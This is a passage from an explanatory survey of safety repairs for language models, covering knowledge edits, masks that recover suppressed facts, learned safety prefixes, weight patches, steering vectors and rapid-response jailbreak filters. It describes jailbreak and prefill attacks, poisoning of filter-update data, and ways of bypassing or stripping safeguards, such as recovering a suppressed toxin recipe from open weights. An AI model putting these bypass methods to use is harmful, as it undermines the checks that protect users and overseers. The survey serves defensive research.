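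Anand's main result is that Qwen, one of the models that seemed undamaged by the MEMIT edits, became worse at answering questions from conflicting documents. He asked it about facts he had not edited and supplied a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.4 per cent after the edits, a much larger drop than on general knowledge. Random weight changes of a similar size did almost no damage in a related test of how well the model's confidence identified its correct choices. An assistant that searches the web could thus become easier to mislead after unrelated corrections. The test was deliberately severe, since every question came with conflicting documents.

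The long sequences in these two studies contained only factual edits. Nobody has shown that a thousand safety edits would fail in the same way, but the experiment with ten safety edits gives little reason to expect them to do better.

### Whether an edit removes the old answer

The picture of a layer as a store suggests that an edit overwrites the old value. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by trying to recover the original facts. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that multiplies the edited matrix entry by entry and switches off the weights under the zeros:

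$$W_{\text{masked}} = \hat W \odot M.$$

The mask was trained to make the original answer more probable than the edited one, switch off few weights and keep the rest of the model's behaviour close to the original. In the ROME experiments, one mask was trained on 3,000 separate edits and tested on 1,700 edits of other facts.

Masking made the original answer more probable than the new one for 68 to 82 per cent of the unseen edits, depending on the model and on whether the edits were made with ROME or MEMIT. The abstract gives the figure as over 70 per cent, but the result for ROME on Qwen2.5 was slightly lower. In a stricter comparison, the masked model's top answer matched the original model's in 60 to 78 per cent of cases. The masks switched off between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the weights in the edited layer.

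The team trained the mask on different facts, so it cannot have supplied the answers itself. The original knowledge must still have been in the model, and the edit had only suppressed it. Measurements inside two of the models suggest that the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and that later attention layers give it so much weight that it drowns out the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the signal at the edited layer was 35 times its normal strength. Removing the excess attention restored the original answer. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, so most of its edits seem to depend on this mechanism.

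Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress a stored fact rather than revise it, which could also explain why changing one fact so often leaves related facts unchanged.

Whether an edit erases knowledge or only suppresses it matters most for safety when other people can obtain the weights. Suppose a developer edits an open model to give a harmless answer instead of the recipe for a toxin. If the recipe is still in the weights, someone who has them may be able to recover it, perhaps with a mask trained on unrelated edits. Users who can reach the model only through a website could not apply a mask, but they might find a prompt that gets around the edit.

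Holmov and colleagues tested only factual edits made with ROME and MEMIT, so their result does not show what DINM does. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training bypasses the weights responsible for harmful output, while DINM reduces the harmfulness of those weights, though only "to a certain extent".

### Taking one edit out again

Suppression leaves the old behaviour in the model, so an overseer who regrets a correction can restore that behaviour. A developer who has kept the original weights and a list of edits can withdraw any edit by reloading those weights and reapplying the other edits. This takes far less computing than repeating a training run, because ROME and MEMIT calculate most of the change with a formula. As with fine-tuning, subtracting a saved change exactly undoes an edit only if it is the most recent one.

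Someone who has only the edited model faces a harder task. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME edit can help to identify the layer someone changed, and how the edited weights can reveal what kind of fact it concerned. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, went on to remove chosen edits while keeping others. They split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one components, ordered by strength:

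$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Earlier work found that edits are concentrated in the strongest components, and that deleting these components removes all the edits together. Jiang and colleagues instead trained gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that shrink individual entries of $u_i$ and $v_i$. They trained the gates until the model's answers about the chosen facts resembled its answers with the strongest components deleted.

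One study made 100 edits to each model and then tried to reverse 50 of them. In Mistral 7B edited with ROME, the next token matched the original model's for 84 per cent of the reversed facts, up from 31 per cent before the reversal. For the 50 edits meant to be kept, it still matched the edited model's in 90 per cent of cases. Edits that AlphaEdit had spread over several layers of Llama 3 8B were much harder to reverse selectively. The next token matched the original model's for only 50 per cent of the reversed facts, and only 57 per cent of the other edits were preserved.

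The method also needs a list of the facts to reverse. If an attacker has secretly edited a model, the overseers must first find out which facts the attacker changed. Jiang and colleagues did not test how mistakes in this list would affect the repair.

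## Safety patches that can be attached and removed

A patch can be removed without reloading the original weights, unlike a weight edit. Arif and colleagues presented such a patch at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. In their scenario, customers report a safety fault to a vendor, and the vendor sends them a patch of about five megabytes instead of a new model.

### A learned prefix before the input

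A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it passes to the first layer. An instruction such as "Generate safe responses" therefore reaches that layer as a few rows of numbers, one per token. Arif and colleagues put 50 extra rows before the user's message and used training to set their values, which need not match any real word, while keeping the model's weights frozen. In Llama 2 7B, each row has 4,096 numbers, so the whole prefix has 204,800, about 0.003 per cent of the number of weights in the model.

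The aim is to make the deployed model $M$ imitate a safer reference model $M'$. If $\pi$ denotes a model's next-token probabilities, the ideal prefix is

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{M'}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_M(\cdot \mid P, x)\big) \Big].$$

This calculation needs the reference model's probabilities, which its owner may not reveal. Arif and colleagues therefore use only the model's written replies, in two stages.

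1. They fine-tune the prefix until $M$ reproduces the reference model's replies. The prefix starts as the embeddings of a short safety instruction.
2. They apply direct preference optimisation to pairs of replies, with the reference model's reply $y_w$ as the better one and the deployed model's reply $y_l$ as the worse one.

The loss for each pair in the second stage is

$$L(P) = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_M(y_w \mid P, x)}{\pi_M(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_M(y_l \mid P, x)}{\pi_M(y_l \mid x)} \right] \right),$$

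where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. If the prefix doubles the probability of the safe reply and halves that of the unsafe one, the bracket equals log 4, or about 1.4. The loss falls as this number rises.

Both stages were necessary. After the first stage alone, the model wrote fluently but remained almost as toxic as before, and it favoured the safe reply in only about half the pairs. The second stage alone reduced toxicity but badly damaged fluency.

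### Toxicity, gender bias and dangerous requests

Arif and colleagues compared each patched model with the original model, the reference model, and the original model given a plain written instruction. To measure toxicity, they used prompts known to provoke offensive text and counted a prompt as a failure if any of several continuations was toxic. The figures in the table are percentages, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

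| Model | Toxic before | Toxic with patch | Toxic, reference model | MMLU before | MMLU with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.8 | 23.3 | 17.5 | 66.0 | 65.9 |
| Aya 23 8B | 88.3 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 49.4 | 44.0 |

The written instruction left toxic rates between 83 and 90 per cent, so the learned patch reduced toxicity much more than the instruction did. The patch barely affected general knowledge in the two Llama models but lowered Aya's score by more than five points. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain, because other experiments in the paper give toxic rates of 12.5 and 43 per cent for a patched Llama 2, and the paper does not explain the difference.

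The second fault was gender bias in text about people and their work. The patch reduced the share of Llama 2's sentences containing gendered words from 29 to 1 per cent. A separate measure compares the probabilities a model assigns to female and male words, whether or not it writes them. On Vicuna 13B, the patch removed gendered words entirely but lowered this imbalance only from 0.45 to 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the reference model.

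Published examples also show a side effect of the patch, where continuations avoid stereotypes but don't address the subject of the prompt. The patched Vicuna 7B continued a sentence about a friend who likes grey and one about a friend who likes collecting with nearly the same description of a sociable person who enjoys travel.

To test the patch on dangerous requests, Arif and colleagues first made three models overly compliant by training them on ordinary instructions. The models then gave unsafe replies to 68 to 70 per cent of 320 harmful requests. A written instruction reduced this to between 28 and 57 per cent, and the patch reduced it to zero. Three kinds of jailbreak also stopped working. But a model that refused everything would get the same scores, and they did not test these refusal patches on harmless requests.

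A rank-16 LoRA patch trained on the same toxicity data lowered the average worst toxicity score to 0.21, compared with 0.24 for the prefix. It had about 200 times as many trainable parameters as the prefix and slowed the model by 24 per cent, while the prefix slowed it by 2.5 per cent. Merging the LoRA matrices into the weights would remove the delay, but the patch would no longer be separate.

### The safer model that must already exist

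Training the toxicity prefix for Llama 2 took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 GPU-hours. Other researchers had already trained the reference model on 24,576 preference pairs, which took roughly 96 GPU-hours. The method therefore takes little data and compute to copy a repair that someone has already made.

Arif and colleagues give three reasons for a vendor with a safer model to send a patch instead of releasing the model itself. A five-megabyte patch is easier to download over a slow connection than a 13-gigabyte model, the vendor may have access to the safer model only through another company's service, and one safer model can supply training replies for many deployed models. Each deployed model still needs its own prefix, but the safer model can belong to a different family. Llama 2 had a toxic rate of 8.3 per cent when patched using replies from a safer Aya model, compared with 18.3 per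 cent when the replies came from a safer Llama 2.

Vendors can easily find a less toxic model, but a newly discovered fault may affect every model they can use. In that case, people could write the safe replies, since both training stages need only text. Arif and colleagues did not test this, and writing a thousand good replies would take much longer than training the prefix.

### One patch for many customers' models

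Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. This can weaken its safety training, even when the data is harmless. Several repair methods prepare a weight difference once and add it to every customer's model. A common version trains a deliberately unsafe copy of the base model and subtracts its weights:

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{deployed}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{customer}} + \lambda \Delta_{\text{safe}}.$$

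The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the repair. The developer can add the patch to any model with the same architecture, but the safer behaviour may not carry over. Suppose a tiny network's tendency to refuse is the product of two weights, both equal to 1 in the base model. A patch that adds 1 to the second weight raises the product from 1 to 2. If a customer's training has lowered the first weight to 0.2, the same patch raises the product only from 0.2 to 0.4. If the first weight has become −1, the patch lowers the product from −1 to −2, making refusal less likely.

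More generally, let $\Delta$ be the customer's update and $\phi$ the patch. For small changes, the patch's effect on the customer's model differs from its effect on the base model by about

$$\Delta^\top H \phi,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. The difference disappears if the output depends linearly on the weights, which is not generally true of a neural network.

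*EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a safety difference to a model reduced the share of unsafe replies from 80 to 2 per cent in a programming model and from 47 to 4 per cent in a mathematics model, but raised it from 8 to 23 per cent in a medical model. The paper's own method trains the safety difference on a linear approximation of the model, which should make it interfere less with other updates.

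Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, instead train one patch against many stages of damage. Their program alternates between two steps:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta L(\theta_{t-1}; \text{harmful answers, ordinary tasks}),$$

$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} - \eta_\phi \nabla_\phi L(\theta_t + \phi_{t-1}; \text{refusals, ordinary tasks}).$$

The first step simulates a customer's training and makes the model slightly less safe. The second freezes that model and adjusts the patch, a LoRA matrix of rank 64, to restore refusals without harming performance on ordinary tasks. Preparing the patch took about 21 minutes, and adding it to a customer's model took 0.41 seconds.

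Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B after simulated customers had fine-tuned them on 100 to 1,000 harmful examples. In all six experiments, the patch made every reply to dangerous questions safe, compared with 2 to 18 per cent of replies without a defence. On the largest harmful dataset, the best competing method reached 23 per cent for Llama and 38 per cent for Qwen. When customers mixed harmful data with an ordinary task, the patch raised the share of safe replies to at least 94 per cent and changed accuracy on the task by at most 1.7 points. Another method, SafeDelta, was slightly safer in some of these mixed cases, but in one it cut accuracy on mathematics from 40 to 2 per cent.

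The team also trained versions of the patch with parts of the procedure missing, which shows how much transfer depends on the simulated damage.

| How the patch was trained | Safe replies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.6% | 68.3% |
| On the undamaged base model only | 16.0% | 65.9% |
| On the most damaged model only | 9.0% | 66.4% |
| On every stage, without ordinary tasks in the second step | 5.1% | 24.7% |
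| Full method | 100.0% | 68.0% |

A patch fitted to one model barely helped the others. Training a patch without ordinary tasks was worse still, because the patched model then repeated the same few tokens.

The successful patch learned to answer every harmful request with the same refusal sentence. Li and colleagues tested it on clearly harmful questions and ordinary tasks, but not on borderline requests such as a chemistry teacher's question about bleach. They also didn't test it against customers who submit many training jobs in search of one that defeats the patch.

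### Adding a vector to the activations

Activation steering adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations inside the network while it processes a message. To compute one, a developer collects pairs of good and bad replies to the same requests, runs the model on them and subtracts the average activations:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ h_\ell(\text{good}_i) - h_\ell(\text{bad}_i) \big], \qquad h_\ell' = h_\ell + k v_\ell.$$

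Steering adds a vector, multiplied by a strength $k$, to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$. The vector is the average activation for refusals minus the average for harmful answers. If these averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector is (2, −1), and at a strength of 0.5 the program adds (1, −0.5) to $h_\ell$. The developer can change the strength for each message without further training.

*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) applied such vectors to Llama 2 7B Chat. One test used an attack that supplies the beginning of an unsafe answer for the model to continue. Strong steering lowered the attack's success rate from 92 to 74 per cent, but a score for helpful conversation fell from 6.53 to 4.67 out of 10.

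To reduce this damage, the team first trained the model to give its usual answers to harmless questions even while steered:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{v,x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta,v}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

The program chose vectors $v$ at random from a set built around concepts such as crime and anger. The original model is $\theta_0$. Although this training could have made steering useless everywhere, Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreaks, apparently because the training questions looked nothing like them. At the strong setting, the attack again succeeded 74 per cent of the time, but the helpfulness score was 5.17 instead of 4.67.

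They also tried steering only the inputs that a classifier flagged as unsafe. A simple classifier using the model's own activations let through 80 per cent of ordinary requests without steering, while Llama Guard 2, a separate model, let through all of them. Selective steering preserved much more helpfulness than steering every input, but gave slightly less protection. With Llama Guard 2, the original model did about as well as the specially trained model without a classifier. However, steering gives no protection against attacks that the classifier misses.

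Steering added little to ordinary safety training. A LoRA patch trained on the same harmlessness data reduced the success rate of the jailbreaks from 20.3 to 14.3 per cent. Combining the patch with the specially trained model and steering lowered the rate to 13.5 per cent, with slightly lower helpfulness. That is a third below the original rate, although the figure in the abstract is a 44 per cent reduction. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering supplements methods such as LoRA rather than replacing them.

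Later work found that a vector can weaken safety even when it isn't meant to affect refusals. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, jailbreak success rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. The effect appears to depend on the angle between the vector and a direction in activation space that other researchers had found to strongly influence refusals. Vectors pointing away from that direction made attacks easier. In the five larger models, the angle explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in how steering affected one type of jailbreak, but in the smallest model it explained almost none.

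This suggests removing the harmful part of a vector before using it. If $\hat r$ is a direction of length 1, the remaining vector is

$$v^* = v - \hat r (\hat r^\top v).$$

Removing the direction (0, 1) from the vector (2, −1) leaves (2, 0). *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) found that the choice of direction matters. On Qwen2.5 7B, steering raised average jailbreak success from 24.5 to 35.0 per cent, and removing the known refusal direction from the steering vector lowered it only to 33.6 per cent. Li and Kasneci then trained a program to find a direction whose removal restores refusals and preserves the intended effect without making the model refuse harmless requests more often. This lowered jailbreak success to 15.7 per cent, below the rate without steering.

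*AlphaSteer* (2025) limits steering on harmless prompts without a separate classifier. It computes a new steering vector from each message's activations, using a function trained to output nearly zero when the prompt is harmless.

### Two patches at once

A vendor will usually have more than one fault to correct. Arif and colleagues describe their patches as composable, but their experiments combining corrections for toxicity and gender bias on Llama 2 7B give little support for this claim.

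| Patch | Prompts with toxic output | Sentences with gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity prefix alone | 43% | 70% |
| Average of separate toxicity and bias prefixes | 100% | 60% |
| Toxicity prefix frozen, bias prefix added | 83% | 15% |
| One prefix trained on toxicity, then bias | 58% | 3% |

In the last two experiments, half the training examples for the second correction were still about toxicity, to limit forgetting. Averaging two prefixes failed because a prefix acts through many nonlinear layers, so the average need not have half the effect of each.

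More surprisingly, the frozen toxicity prefix lost most of its benefit once the second patch was attached, even though none of its values changed. Attention combines information from both prefixes, so the second can change the effect of the first. Storing a correction separately therefore does not guarantee that it will keep working when another is attached.

Adding a third correction, for dangerous requests, made the forgetting worse. With three separate prefixes, the model refused all the dangerous requests in the test, but the toxic rate rose to 93 per cent. With one prefix trained on all three faults in turn, the toxic rate was 85 per cent. Li, Fastowski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that steering vectors have a similar problem and work less well when they target several behaviours at once.

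### How far the comparison with software holds

A patch can have a version number, and a vendor can return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. Removing a single correction is harder when several are in use. If a developer trained a bias prefix after a frozen toxicity prefix, detaching the bias prefix restores the earlier patched model exactly. Detaching the toxicity prefix leaves a bias prefix that was trained only with the toxicity prefix attached. If one prefix contains both corrections, neither can be detached alone. Subtracting a TRACE patch, like subtracting any other weight change, is exact only until the customer trains the model again.

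Patches can also interact, so safety tests on each patch alone are not enough. If customers can choose freely among ten patches, there are 1,024 possible combinations to test. A vendor could instead release the patches in a fixed order, which leaves only 11 versions to test, counting the original, but customers would then have to accept corrections they did not need.

A programmer reviewing a software patch can read the changed lines, and version-control tools warn when two patches alter the same line. A learned prefix is a set of 204,800 numbers whose effects depend on the rest of the model, so developers can't check it in either way. A steering vector is a little easier to inspect, because developers can measure how far it points away from refusals before they use it. But Li and Kasneci's results show that the known refusal direction misses much of the harm, so developers still have to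 test the patched model's behaviour.

Easy removal can also be a weakness. A company that hosts a model can make sure every message passes through the patch, but anyone running a downloaded copy can leave it out. Sending a patch to customers therefore protects those who want a safer model but doesn't stop others from keeping the old behaviour.

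## An input filter retrained from one example of each attack

A company that hosts a language model can leave the model unpatched and instead update the guard that checks each request before the model receives it. If $f$ is the policy and $g$ is the guard, which outputs 1 for requests to block, users see

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a refusal} & \text{if } g(x) = 1, \\ f(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 0. \end{cases}$$

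A new guard can turn replies into refusals, or refusals into replies, but it cannot change a reply that both the old and new guards let through. It therefore suits faults where refusing is an acceptable fix. An assistant that wrongly says bleach is safe to mix with ammonia needs a better answer, which this kind of guard can't supply.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed defending against jailbreaks by quickly updating the input filter. They point out that attackers have publicly broken many other defences within hours of release. A developer would watch for successful attacks and retrain the filter after seeing one example of each type, instead of trying to build a model that resists every attack.

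### From one report to a thousand examples

A single reported attack provides little training data for an input filter, so Peng and colleagues use a language model to write variations of the attack. The update takes five steps.

1. The developer finds a request of a new type that got past the guard.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind the request and applies it to other harmful purposes, in about 1,000 attempts for each type of attack.
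3. A program combines these examples with an equal number of harmless queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.
4. The program fine-tunes the guard on the combined data with LoRA, using each example once.
5. It adjusts the score above which the guard blocks a request, so that the system refuses as many harmless training queries as before.

Without the last step, a guard could appear to improve by blocking more of everything. The study used Llama Guard 2, a guard with eight billion weights. The training data for six types of attack contained about 6,000 attacks and 6,000 harmless queries, enough for about 375 gradient steps in batches of 32.

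The team tested the updated guard in front of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used separate sets of 100 harmful requests for training, for testing the same six types of attack, and for testing altered versions of each type. The altered versions simulated attackers who change their methods once the old ones stop working.

After the guard was retrained on one example of each attack type, attack success fell by 99.6 per cent on those types and by 93.6 per cent on the altered versions. Refusals of harmless WildChat queries rose only slightly.

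The refusal result is less reassuring than it looks because the harmless training queries also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may partly have adapted to that collection. The WildChat queries had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so they probably included few borderline requests, such as a chemistry teacher's question about bleach, which would be a harder test.

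### Why more examples helped more than a better generator

Peng and colleagues varied the number of generated examples and the model that wrote them. Averaged over seen and altered versions, attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeeded 12 per cent of the time without generated examples and about 1.3 per cent of the time with 1,000 attempts to generate examples per attack type. Replacing the weakest generating model, with eight billion weights, with the strongest, with 405 billion, cut attack success by only about 40 per cent, and results for the models in between did not improve steadily with the model's ability.

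The ninefold reduction must have come from the variety of the generated examples rather than from longer training, because when the team had fewer examples, they repeated them until the dataset was as large as the full one.

A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the gradient for example $i$ is $c + d_i$, where $c$ comes from the strategy that all the examples share and $d_i$ from the subject and wording of that one example. The average over $n$ examples is

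$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c + d_i) = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i.$$

If the $d_i$ have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, the typical length of the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 examples, it is about 32 times smaller than with one. Repeating a single example 1,000 times does not shrink it, so the guard learns the subject of the report along with the strategy. Real variations on one report resemble each other, so 1,000 of them would shrink the term by less than a factor of 32.

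The generating model's task is easier than an attacker's, because it starts from an attack that already works and only has to apply it to new subjects. Even a modest model can often do this, though Peng and colleagues found many generated examples that did not follow the original attack faithfully. They also suggest that a general knowledge score does not measure some things that matter here, such as how varied a model's output is and how strongly its safety training makes it resist the task.

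### Written patterns and a learned filter

The study also tested a symbolic update, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a regular expression (a character pattern) for every reported or generated attack. A program checked that each pattern matched its attack and none of a fixed set of harmless queries. If a pattern failed, the program sent it back with an explanation, and the model had up to five attempts. The finished filter blocked any request that matched at least one pattern.

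With just one example of each attack type, the patterns cut the success of those attacks more than 15-fold. But they lost much more of their effectiveness on altered versions of the attacks than the fine-tuned guard did. Adding generated examples also helped the patterns less than it helped the guard, roughly halving attack success.

An engineer building a spam filter from the message "claim your free prize" might write a pattern for "free" followed by "prize". The pattern catches every message containing those words in that order, but misses "a gift at no cost". A language model has already learned that the two phrases mean much the same, so training the guard on one is likely to raise its score for the other. Shared weights, which spoiled the toy assistant's answer about storing bleach, extend the guard's correction to attacks nobody has reported.

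The patterns have other advantages. If $M_i$ is the set of requests that pattern $i$ matches, the filter blocks

$$B = M_1 \cup M_2 \cup \dots \cup M_n.$$

Adding a pattern to the filter can only enlarge the set of requests it blocks, so every earlier correction survives. Deleting a pattern unblocks exactly the requests that only it matched. When a customer complains about a refusal, an engineer can see which pattern caused it and test a narrower one in seconds. By contrast, nobody can list in advance which requests a retrained neural guard will block.

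False alarms accumulate for the same reason that corrections survive. If 6,000 patterns each wrongly match one harmless request in a million, and no two match the same request, the filter refuses 0.6 per cent of harmless traffic. A person can also read a list of 6,000 machine-written patterns only one entry at a time. In the hospital laboratory, the pathologist chose the condition that made medical sense, whereas the program here accepted any pattern that passed its checks, even one that matched a phrase that was in the attack only by chance.

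Peng and colleagues tried three other defences: a simple classifier that compared numerical summaries of requests, a guard that received five similar attacks as examples before each decision, and a reminder added to the user's message. All three reduced attack success, but the fine-tuned guard did best overall.

A neural guard is also easier to restore than the large model behind it. To withdraw a correction, a developer can delete the report and its generated variations, then repeat the few hundred training steps from the guard's original weights. Adding each new correction to the already updated guard would be faster still, but could make it forget what it learned earlier. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested this by applying a LoRA update after each new type of attack. After the last update, the guard's median F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 85 per cent on prompts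 like those in its original training. This suggests that it kept its original abilities, but the test did not cover the attacks it had learned in earlier updates.

### Detection, speed and the harm of one failure

None of this helps until someone notices the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful reply afterwards, through analysis too slow to run while the user waits. The harm done before the repair is then roughly

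$$H = m\,h\,(T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{repair}}),$$

where $m$ is the number of successful misuses per day and $h$ is the harm from each. If an attack circulates for 20 days before anyone reports it and the repair takes three, halving the repair time removes only a day and a half of exposure. Halving the detection time removes ten days.

If a single reply can cause a disaster, even an immediate repair comes too late. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend the approach mainly for failures that each do little harm, or for misuse that requires a long series of successful requests. They also warn that attackers who know how the update works may design attacks around it.

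Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) applies the argument to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company assumes that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a repair within days could interrupt the project. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a little help is enough. It expected effective, publicly known jailbreaks that cover most questions in this area to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast depends on finding the attacks promptly. To find them, Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for reports, runs slower classifiers over past conversations and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets.

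An updated guard also has to be running to block attacks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not check any traffic from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access. Retraining the classifiers during those months could not have blocked anything on those platforms.

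The reports themselves need checking too, because, as *Rapid Poison* (2026) found, attackers can tamper with the examples that feed this kind of update.

### How developers update their guards

Anthropic trains its deployed guards from written rules, a method introduced in its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A "constitution" describes which content the guard should allow and which it should block, and a language model generates training examples from it (paper quoted in Willison, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). Developers can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples. The change takes effect only after retraining, whereas some other guards take their written rules as input with every request.

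The May 2025 safeguards report tested rapid response on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier classifier. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variations on those from the first half and trained a new classifier on them. Attack success on the second half fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Real attackers wrote the later prompts, so this test is more realistic than one that uses alterations chosen by researchers, though some attackers may have been repeating their own earlier methods.

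Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected to complete many such repairs in one to ten days, and allowed weeks or months for attacks that required a new kind of defence. False alarms also increased, from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent on a set of advanced biology questions. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless biology would probably reduce them.

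OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a slower exchange with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Between May and August 2025, the institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by training its classifiers further and to others by changing the product or how it enforced its policies. The two teams met roughly once a week. By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. OpenAI does not say how long each repair took. It fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a US government team reporting them, but these were security vulnerabilities in the product, not classifier errors.

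Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a retrained classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The model returned on 1 July. The 19-day suspension included a joint review with the government, so its length doesn't show how long the repair took. Anthropic also says that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, which would make the original failure less serious than the suspension suggests.

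The 99 per cent figure covers the technique in the report, and Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions, where Peng and colleagues saw the largest differences between defences. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In June, shortly after the model's release, an Anthropic spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

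Such mistakes can be rarer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a system that refuses only 0.05 per cent of production traffic. Anthropic explains that a light classifier handles most conversations and passes doubtful ones to a second stage, which checks them more closely. For Fable 5, however, the company deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and sent these to a less capable model.

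In August 2026 Anthropic loosened its biology classifier. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the system now switches to the weaker model about 85 per cent less often after biology questions. The company checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but does not publish how many it missed before and after. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 per cent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the new rules allow users to search for software vulnerabilities, so some of the reduction comes from a changed definition of what to block rather than a more accurate classifier.

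Outsiders still have little evidence on how quickly these repairs happen or how long they last. One of Anthropic's Risk Reports has a section on the availability and remediation of universal jailbreaks, but the company's announcements about Fable 5 do not give the time from report to working repair or the share of repaired attacks that later succeed in altered form. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a five-level severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, based on what an attack makes possible, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The draft does not set a repair deadline for each level. For the most severe attacks, Anthropic has promised to start temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

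## A guard that learns written rules from user reports

Anthropic has to retrain its classifiers after it rewrites their constitution. If a guard reads its rules along with every request, its operators can change its behaviour by editing them. They still have to know which rules to write, and they will discover much of what a company's staff and customers object to only after people start using the system. For example, whether an assistant may mention a client's insurance details to a colleague depends on whether that colleague needs to know them.

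*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that learns such rules from its mistakes. LiSA (Lifelong Safety Adaptation) leaves the guard's weights unchanged and gives it a memory of rules in plain English, which a second language model writes from users' reports.

### From a report to a rule

The guard makes one decision about each proposed action, to allow it or refuse it. The memory grows through a daily cycle.

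1. Users report some of the guard's mistakes, along with the decision they think was right.
2. At the end of the day, a larger language model reads the new reports and writes up to three broad rules, each recommending one decision for a type of case.
3. A program groups rules with similar meanings, keeps one from each group and adds up the evidence for the whole group.
4. The program also groups similar past cases. Where a group contains both decisions, it writes narrower local rules listing how the allowed cases differ from the refused ones.
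5. When a new case arrives, the program retrieves up to two broad and two local rules that resemble it. It drops any broad rule with too little evidence and puts the rest in the guard's prompt.

If no rule is left, the guard decides as it did before it had a memory.

One broad rule from the experiments allows people in confidential jobs to share public information, such as the schedule of an event. Local rules handle cases where a broad rule would be too coarse. Several reports were about telling someone that a friend, Ben, had attended a public lecture. Telling them was acceptable when the lecture was an interfaith dialogue, but not when a fringe group had organised it.

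A local rule is similar to an exception in ripple-down rules, except that a program picks the distinguishing condition instead of an expert. The program can pick a bad condition. For Ben's lecture, it also listed a difference in wording as decisive: Emily "expressed concern" in one case, while Sarah "shared her growing fears" in the other. That is not a good reason to treat the cases differently.

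### How much evidence a broad rule needs

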